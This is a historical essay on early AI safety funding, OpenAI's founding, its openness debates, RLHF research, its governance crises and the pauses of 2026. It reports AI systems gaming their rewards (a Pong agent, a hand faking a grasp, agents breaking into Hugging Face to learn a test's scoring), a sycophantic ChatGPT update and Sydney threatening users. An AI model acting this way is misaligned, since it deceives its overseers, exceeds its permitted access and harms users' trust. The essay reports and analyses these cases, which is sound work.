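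### Thirty million dollars for a seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant, of $10 million a year for three years, to OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory whose founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015. Open Philanthropy received no shares. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

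OpenAI originally asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, although it knew that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the case for the grant "hinges on" the benefits of the partnership, particularly the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

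Open Philanthropy expected that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was right about OpenAI's importance. It also argued that nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be more useful than a bet on one line of research.

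Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers take these ties into account but did not remove the conflict of interest. Both men had also helped to review MIRI, and Open Philanthropy's preference for safety research closely tied to advanced machine learning rested largely on its own and its advisers' intuitions. The advisers may well have been right, and few other people were qualified to give an opinion. Still, advisers who work at the leading laboratories are likely to tell a donor that those laboratories matter a great deal.

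Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the $30 million grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained approval from it, because the money meant little to an organisation that had been promised so much. If he was right, the grant did little to speed up OpenAI's research directly, but it made OpenAI look like a good place to work to talented people who worried about AI.

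### Independence or access

The table separates what donors promised from what they awarded or invested. Multi-year awards are totals for the whole period. The figure for Musk is an estimate that assumes all of Open Philanthropy's contribution was part of FLI's $6.5 million.

| Donor and recipient | Promised | Awarded or invested | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and others to Vicarious, 2012 | – | $15 million from all investors | Useful AI modelled on the brain, built by the right people |
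| Musk to FLI, 2015 | $10 million | About $5.3 million in the first round | Research to keep AI beneficial |
| Open Philanthropy to FLI, 2015 | – | $1.19 million | More projects in the same round |
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2016 | – | $500,000 for one year | Support despite strong doubts |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, 2017 | – | $30 million over three years | Influence on safety and governance |
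| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2017 | – | $3.75 million over three years | General support for an unusual approach |

Independent researchers can publish what they find and criticise any company. A professor who takes up safety also trains students, and may persuade colleagues who would ignore MIRI. For this reason Open Philanthropy also gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start a centre for AI safety under Russell. Grants like these do little to speed up the race to build AI, but AI companies can ignore the results.

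People inside a leading laboratory can see what its systems are like and raise problems before decisions are final. But a donor who pays for this access is usually also paying for capability research, and a board director has to keep much of what happens confidential. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it did not know enough about Vicarious to say whether it was a leading laboratory like DeepMind and OpenAI, because the company published so little. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had joined Vicarious's board in 2012.

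Open Philanthropy also disliked paying too large a share of any organisation's budget, since it might then have to choose between giving bad guidance and leaving the organisation accountable to nobody. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other donors. But those donors also limited Open Philanthropy's influence, because OpenAI could manage without its money.

Thirty million dollars would have paid for more than four competitions the size of FLI's, but would not necessarily have produced four times as much good research. In 2015 a little over $7 million had covered all the proposals the reviewers thought strongest, and few people were ready to do this work. Open Philanthropy could have spent more on training new researchers, but they would have needed years to become useful.

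Moskovitz has since defended the OpenAI grant on an online forum. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. He said that legal reasons might limit what he could share, and that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. He saw practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money, which is surely right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit company somewhat sooner, so he hoped the grant had slowed AI down.

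This is possible, but a laboratory with more money can also run more experiments before it has to look for investors. Moskovitz named no decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was there, although Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it would judge the partnership partly by such concrete differences. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and helped found a rival, Anthropic. He later joined Anthropic, where he works on its policy for handling the risks of more capable models, according to the OECD's profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

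## OpenAI: building AGI as a safety measure

OpenAI's founders saw the laboratory itself as a way to make AI safer. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the fifty best researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that mostly became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

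### The case for a rival to Google

By late June Altman had a more detailed plan. Seven to ten people would start work on the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest kind of future. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, which he hoped would reduce the conflict of interest. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

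This is the race argument, with Google as the competitor nobody should trust. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015, and that there was "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also described asking Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Musk was recounting a private conversation many years later, in a lawsuit he wanted to win, but his fear of Google was real at the time. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

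The founders' plan dealt mainly with one of two dangers. Nick Bostrom calls them the control problem, how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, how to get the people who control it to use it for everyone's benefit. A nonprofit that shares its technology might help with the political problem, although five people deciding on behalf of the world is not very different from what the founders feared at Google. Such a nonprofit does nothing by itself to solve the control problem. OpenAI (2015) announced itself that December and warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", but it did not mention any safety research.

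OpenAI intensified the competition for researchers from its first day. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. One of the researchers had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

### A billion dollars, mostly unpaid

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI announced that figure and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

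| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's original target, 2015 | $100 million |
| Public pledge, December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Total donations from Musk | Less than $45 million |
| Total donations from everyone else | More than $90 million |
| Investment raised by 2026 | About $175 billion |

The donation figures come from OpenAI (2024), which published them while defending itself against Musk. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million. With either figure for Musk, the nonprofit received about a seventh of the $1 billion pledged. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore more than a fifth of all donations, and mattered much more than it seemed to when compared with the pledge.

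Altman testified that Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, leaving OpenAI with very little cash. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half of that. The last figure in the table also comes from Altman's testimony, and nearly all of that money arrived after OpenAI had stopped relying on donations.

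### How open OpenAI should be

OpenAI announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, an acquaintance sent Musk a blog post called *Should AI Be Open?* and warned that this policy might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the worry for his colleagues: if a hard takeoff is possible and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one.

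Sutskever did not dispute this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. In his view, the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

People who worried about safety disagreed among themselves about openness, as Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported a few months later. The most careful analysis came from Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He considered separately the different things a laboratory might share:

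| What a laboratory shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Good for the economy now, but dangerous close to superintelligence because it tightens the race |
| Safety techniques and warnings about risks | Good, as long as they don't reveal too much else |
| What its systems can do and what it expects next | Mixed: the public can prepare, but rivals may speed up |
| Its goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |

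Sharing algorithms causes trouble at the end of the race. If everyone has the same code, developers differ only in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can wait and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a rival go first. The same applies if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. Shorter leads would be especially bad for Shane Legg's strategy of making the leading design safe as it takes shape, since that strategy depends on a late pause more than any other.

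Openness can also help safety, because outsiders who can examine a system might notice problems its developers would rather not see. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, since a system that can't do its job fails visibly.

In March 2016, Brockman prepared another argument for a *Wired* journalist. If many AIs had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Bostrom doubted this, because competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. If laboratories copied one another's code, their AIs might also share a flaw and fail together.

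Bostrom accepted that a laboratory could publish freely at first and stop later. The early openness would do little harm, because anything published then would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. Sutskever had almost exactly this in mind. But Bostrom noted that a policy of openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI if the laboratory can reverse it. OpenAI had offered openness as a reason to trust it more than Google, while its founders privately expected to stop being open.

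Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that Google could copy any advance OpenAI published and immediately use it on a much larger scale. An open laboratory too poor to compete might therefore make things worse.

OpenAI did become less open. In 2019 it waited about nine months before releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared misuse. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, and gave competition as a reason alongside safety. By then secrecy was also good for business, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to caution.

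### Teaching an agent what people want

Dario Amodei led a small safety team at OpenAI that included Paul Christiano. The team's best-known early result was its 2017 work with DeepMind on learning from human preferences. The work addressed a basic weakness of reinforcement learning, the need for someone to define the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a clean table. If the designers write a simple formula instead, the agent often finds a way to score well without doing what they wanted. A person could reward the agent directly, but it may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone can watch.

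Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second neural network to predict what a person would like. Three things then happen at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and learns to get as much of the predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call a pair equal or skip it.
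3. The second network, called a reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. Let R(A) and R(B) be the totals for two clips. The model's predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the model gives the person about a 73 percent chance of choosing A. If the person chooses B, training lowers the numbers for moments like those in A and raises them for moments like those in B. To allow for careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which reduces the 73 percent to about 71.

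They first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the agent. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent that could see the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning in some games and worse in others, and in Q*bert it never got past the first level. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for succeeding.

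People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Five hours of comparisons would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing needed to train an Atari agent.

The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which there was no formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the evidence that non-experts can teach an agent comes from the other tasks. Each robotics result with human feedback came from a single run, which makes exact comparisons between results less reliable.

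The experiments also produced a failure. In some tests a program replaced the person and always chose the clip with the higher real score. When it gave all its feedback at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the real reward, and the agent optimised for that part. Fresh feedback during training mostly prevented this by correcting the reward model when the strange behaviour appeared.

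Feedback doesn't help when the person giving it can't see the problem. In a blog post about the work, OpenAI described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The agent learns to do what looks good to the person judging it, and a more capable agent has more ways to look good. Yudkowsky's AI that passes 10,000 tests because it wants people to smile has the same fault on a much larger scale.

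### From backflips to ChatGPT

People can recognise a helpful answer, just as they can recognise a backflip, but they can't define either in a formula. A language model trained only to predict text will often continue a question with more questions. In 2019 OpenAI researchers had people compare passages of text instead of clips, and used the comparisons to train GPT-2.

One night, while the researchers were asleep, a mistake in their code reversed the sign of the reward, so GPT-2 learned to write whatever people would rate worst. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by morning the model wrote nothing else. In 2001 Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that would recognise and discard any goal that came from a typing error. GPT-2 could not do this, and the researchers had to find the mistake themselves.

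OpenAI used the method on its much larger model GPT-3 in early 2022 and called the result InstructGPT. About forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well with it. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks where it had to rely on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

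OpenAI used nearly the same procedure on conversations to train ChatGPT, which it released that November. The safety team's method was now central to the company's most important product. The method still had its original weakness, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they wrote.

### Computing power and the fight for control

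In 2016 Sutskever thought ideas mattered more than big computers. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A laboratory now needed ten to a hundred times more computing power than before just to be competitive. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion, but OpenAI could not hope to raise anything close to $10 billion in donations.

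In July he listed what OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, an expansion from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, growth from 55 people to 200 by 2020, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Nothing on the list concerned safety. In the same email he promised that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a neural network misidentify it. Researchers were still working on them years later.

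The founders agreed that they would probably need a for-profit company, but disagreed about who should run it. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. He said his control would shrink quickly, to about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and that the arrangement he wanted would leave him free to "become a dictator". In the same message they told Altman that they didn't understand why he so badly wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough.

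Here the founders were applying their argument about Google to one another. Less than two years after starting the laboratory together, each of them could find reasons not to trust the others with AGI, which is a serious weakness of the race argument.

Brockman and Sutskever said they would like OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. According to notes by Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis on a conversation with Altman, Karnofsky disliked the for-profit plan and might have given more money to prevent it; Altman mentioned $100 million. But on 6 November Brockman wrote in private notes that "we truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company. Musk's lawyers quoted this in court, and OpenAI replied in *The truth elon left out* with a longer extract, in which the founders also discuss working inside Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google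 at "0%. Not 1%."

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, stated that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also made an unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

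Such a promise could do a lot of good. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that helps the leader instead of racing it leaves one fewer competitor, which gives the leader less reason to cut its precautions. The promise also answers a common objection to the race argument by stating when the careful group would leave the race.

But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is value-aligned, whether it cares enough about safety and how likely it is to succeed. People who have spent years trying to beat a rival will seldom think highly of its values. Amodei's company, Anthropic, seems to be the kind of rival the clause describes, and the two companies have competed hard. OpenAI hasn't clearly broken the promise, since outsiders can't tell from the charter when the promise applies.

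### The capped-profit company

Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the new for-profit company in March 2019. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. Any returns beyond investors' caps would belong to the nonprofit, whose board would control the company and put the charter ahead of profits. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on conflicts between investors and the mission. OpenAI would be "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built a safe AGI.

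About fifteen months later, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Altman has always defended the change of structure as necessary. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he said at the 2026 trial that it was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He was probably right that donations would not have paid for GPT-4. But this justifies the change only if the world needed OpenAI at the frontier, which depends on OpenAI being safer than the companies it was racing.

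The board's control was supposed to make sure of that. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that the reasons included concerns about his honesty and his "resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever, another director, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Almost all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever signed their letter because he feared the company would be destroyed, and Altman was back within five days.

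In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted contracts that would let the Singularity Institute's engineers leave together if a bad board interfered with their work. OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to leave together is. But the board was the safeguard in OpenAI's design, and the employees, many of whom owned valuable stakes in the company, could overrule it.

In October 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion to a more ordinary for-profit company, which removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit got about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors. This leaves it better off than under the old rules if OpenAI is only a successful business, but much worse off if OpenAI builds AGI, as it was founded to do, and becomes far more valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have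 received nothing under the old rules and now gets about $260 billion. If AGI made the company worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and now gets about $2.6 trillion.

Musk asked the court to undo the conversion. In May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to ABC News, the judge had also kept the wider dangers of AI out of the case, telling the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

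### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and the former DeepMind researcher Leike. The team was given four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The preference method could not do this, because it depends on a person being able to tell which of two answers is better. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

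The promise applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If it had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, it could keep the promise with 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total. Even so, the promise was more definite than anything in the charter, and an outsider with access to the accounts could have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

*Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received its share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. That month Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At the trial Sutskever still described the team's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

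Later in 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, a team member, was free to look for another job at the company but found none that would let her do the same work. She testified that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. OpenAI continued safety research, keeping other safety researchers and moving some people from both teams to other groups. But it had promised long-term work a fixed share of a scarce resource to protect it from short-term demands, and that protection failed within months.

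### The break-in and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and in November California sued the company, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate.

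The motive METR described is familiar. The Pong agent and the simulated hand also pursued a score in ways their designers hadn't intended, but they couldn't do any harm outside a simulation.

OpenAI responded more strongly than its record since 2023 might suggest. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

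Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These decisions are the best evidence so far for the founders' view that a safety-minded developer should be at the frontier, because a group that only wrote about safety could not have stopped the training or withheld the model. The decisions also show that pausing was still possible despite competition, which Bostrom feared might prevent it. But the September pause lasted eleven days, much less than the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example.

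## What these choices did to the pace of AI and to the safety field

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted OpenAI to stop, so Altman may have enjoyed giving him this credit, but Altman was in a good position to know why the company was founded.

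Organisations that worried about superintelligence could speed up AI in three ways. They could try to build AGI themselves. Their talks, books and conferences could attract founders and investors. And their safety methods could make AI products more useful, which brings in money for more capability research.

The Singularity Institute's attempts to build AI had almost no effect on its pace. The institute cancelled Flare, and OpenCog had little influence on the neural networks that came later. DeepMind and OpenAI produced many of the advances that turned AI into a huge industry. The early organisations therefore affected the pace of AI mainly if, without them, DeepMind and OpenAI would have started later or not at all.

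### What a claim about causes needs

Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders meet Peter Thiel, but this alone doesn't show that he brought AGI closer. That also depends on how long DeepMind would otherwise have taken to find its first investor and how much of the field's progress depended on DeepMind, and nobody knows either figure. To use invented numbers, if DeepMind would have needed another year and was responsible for a tenth of the field's progress, the introduction brought AGI about five weeks closer. If DeepMind would have needed only another month, the introduction brought AGI about three days closer.

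| Link | Evidence for it | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky helped DeepMind to find Thiel | Thiel reportedly provided £1.4 million of its first £2 million | Hassabis could have found another investor |
| DeepMind provoked OpenAI | The founders' emails name Google as the rival they feared | Google's other AI laboratory might have worried them enough |
| Research on human preferences led to ChatGPT | OpenAI used the method to train it | A chatbot that imitated good conversations might have done as well |
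| OpenAI led to Anthropic | Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI | They could have worked on similar models elsewhere |

Credit for a chain like this can also add up to more than 100%. If two people start a company that neither would have started alone, each can claim full credit for its existence. So Altman could be right about Yudkowsky, and someone else could say the same about Legg or Thiel without contradicting him.

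### Wei Dai's case against the plan to build

Wei Dai had criticised the Singularity Institute's plans since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he looks back at MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. He thinks the plan would have been bad even if alignment had been technically easy, so he rejects the defence that it was worth trying because nobody knew then how hard alignment would be.

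Dai's first reason is that MIRI would have relied on its own answers to disputed philosophical questions, such as what makes a moral claim true, to give an AI good goals. He thought Yudkowsky was too confident in those answers, and that it was a mistake to work on such questions under a deadline and then build the results into a machine.

The next reason is that a team can easily miss some safety problems, which Dai calls "illegible". He argued that a small team could never justifiably be sure it had found them all. In his view, a cautious team would therefore never launch its AI, which made the plan pointless, and only a reckless team would launch. He again compared this with cryptographers' security proofs, which can turn out to be wrong after years of public checking. MIRI would have had a much harder problem than cryptographers, far fewer people to check the work, and a need for speed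 and secrecy.

Success would also have given a small group enormous power over everyone else, and Dai thought most people would have refused if asked. He argued that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it very hard for anyone who wanted to stop AI to get attention or money.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Dai had combined two separate decisions: trying to build a Friendly AI, and telling people loudly that superintelligence was possible and dangerous. Byrnes thought the second may well have brought AGI closer, but that MIRI's plans to build and Yudkowsky's talks and introductions could each have happened without the other. He doubted that Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful, since DeepMind took a completely different technical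 approach.

The documents mostly support Byrnes. Legg said in 2008 that a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to win, and in 2015 Altman and Musk were afraid of Google, not MIRI. DeepMind was already three years old in 2013, so only the institute's earlier plans could have inspired it. Legg got the idea of AGI from publicity. According to an article Dai cites, he first heard of it in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, but Legg himself credits a book by Ray Kurzweil.

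But the two decisions are harder to separate than Byrnes suggests. The institute held its conferences partly to find money and people for its own plans. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky explained the institute's mission by saying that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that "someone" was "us". OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way four years later, which they could do without fearing MIRI.

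As Byrnes pointed out, Dai had suggested an alternative in 2004, which was for the institute to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". But publicity about how powerful AI could become might have attracted ambitious founders too. Byrnes was still inclined to favour such warnings, because people whose lives are at risk should normally be told.

Byrnes thought Dai's other objections described misfortunes that nobody could avoid, because a large international project would probably also overlook hidden problems, rely on doubtful philosophy and give a few people too much power. Another reply argued that listing the plan's faults does not refute it, since supporters had always presented it as very bad but better than every alternative. Dai preferred to slow AI down and produce more exceptionally intelligent people first. Byrnes answered that today's geniuses have done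 more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that more of them might speed up both.

Some readers doubted that MIRI had ever had such a plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade. He remembered them trying to solve alignment, build a public research field and improve the judgement of people in power. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, remembered discussions about using a limited AI to do something drastic, such as melting every graphics processor in the world so that nobody else could train an AI. When Taylor suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, colleagues said that would be far too small. After these objections, Dai changed "take over the world" in his post to "world-altering", but he maintained that the original plan was real. MIRI's statements of purpose support him for the 2000s, but by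 2013 MIRI would build an AI only "as necessary".

Dai's claim about lost attention is harder to check. He suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building a Friendly AI had discouraged work on enhancing human intelligence. Another participant recalled people giving a different reason, that they assumed MIRI was already working on it. This is weak evidence, but in a small field where everyone looks to one organisation, a wrong belief about what it is doing can mean that nobody works on a subject.

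### How much research on human preferences sped up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of a safety method improving a product. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing it.

Christiano had always expected RLHF to fail on problems where people can't judge the answer. He wanted to get to those problems, but before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought that even training an AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He therefore saw RLHF as a basic step that researchers had to complete before anyone would work on the next one. He had considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

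He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought this probably put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten.

Habryka thought this was far too low. ChatGPT had just become the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and he believed RLHF was almost all that distinguished it from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that at least half of its effect came from RLHF.

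Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and because the underlying model had improved a lot since 2020 without the public noticing. He thought people would have discovered this improvement soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out, and that a version that only imitated good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

They came closer to agreeing when they compared the $10 billion with total investment in AI. Habryka guessed that the world was investing $200–500 billion a year, which would mean ChatGPT had raised the total by 2–5 percent, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. Another commenter thought the large technology companies could not be spending as much as Habryka assumed. If so, $10 billion would be a bigger share of the total, but it would also be harder to believe that one product had caused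 the increase.

| Estimate | What it measures | Time saved on the way to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5 percent rise in investment for one year | Less than a week |
| Christiano | Releasing ChatGPT at all | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The extra investment and racing after ChatGPT | About 8–16 weeks |

Christiano thought a lasting 2–5 percent increase might save one or two weeks. Habryka believed the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, making it three to five times as harmful, which gives three to ten weeks. He added more for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. He also worried that it had brought Microsoft and Google fully into the competition, since he considered them less careful than the leading AGI laboratories.

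Two versions of GPT-3.5 allow a rough test of how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI trained the first to imitate the answers that people had rated highest, and the next with full RLHF. Christiano described the difference as real but modest. But OpenAI used human ratings for both, so the comparison is weak evidence about a chatbot made without them. OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the training.

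A second test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened users. Habryka accepted an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, arguing that older models without RLHF repeated themselves less than Sydney did. Both arguments relied on guesses about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

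Christiano was sure somebody would otherwise have developed the method once it became commercially important, and named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stopped if someone had argued that the work would speed up AI. He also pointed out that the only other laboratory with a comparable system was Anthropic, which largely consisted of the same people. This weakens the claim that outsiders were about to do the same thing, though outsiders had less reason to hurry before anyone had shown that chatbots could make so much money.

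In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader said that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano had done neither good nor harm. Christiano replied that most scientific work only makes something happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. But such work can bring harm sooner as well as good. If he brought useful safety research forward by two years and AGI by a week, the trade looks excellent, though it looks much worse if safety researchers could not use those two years.

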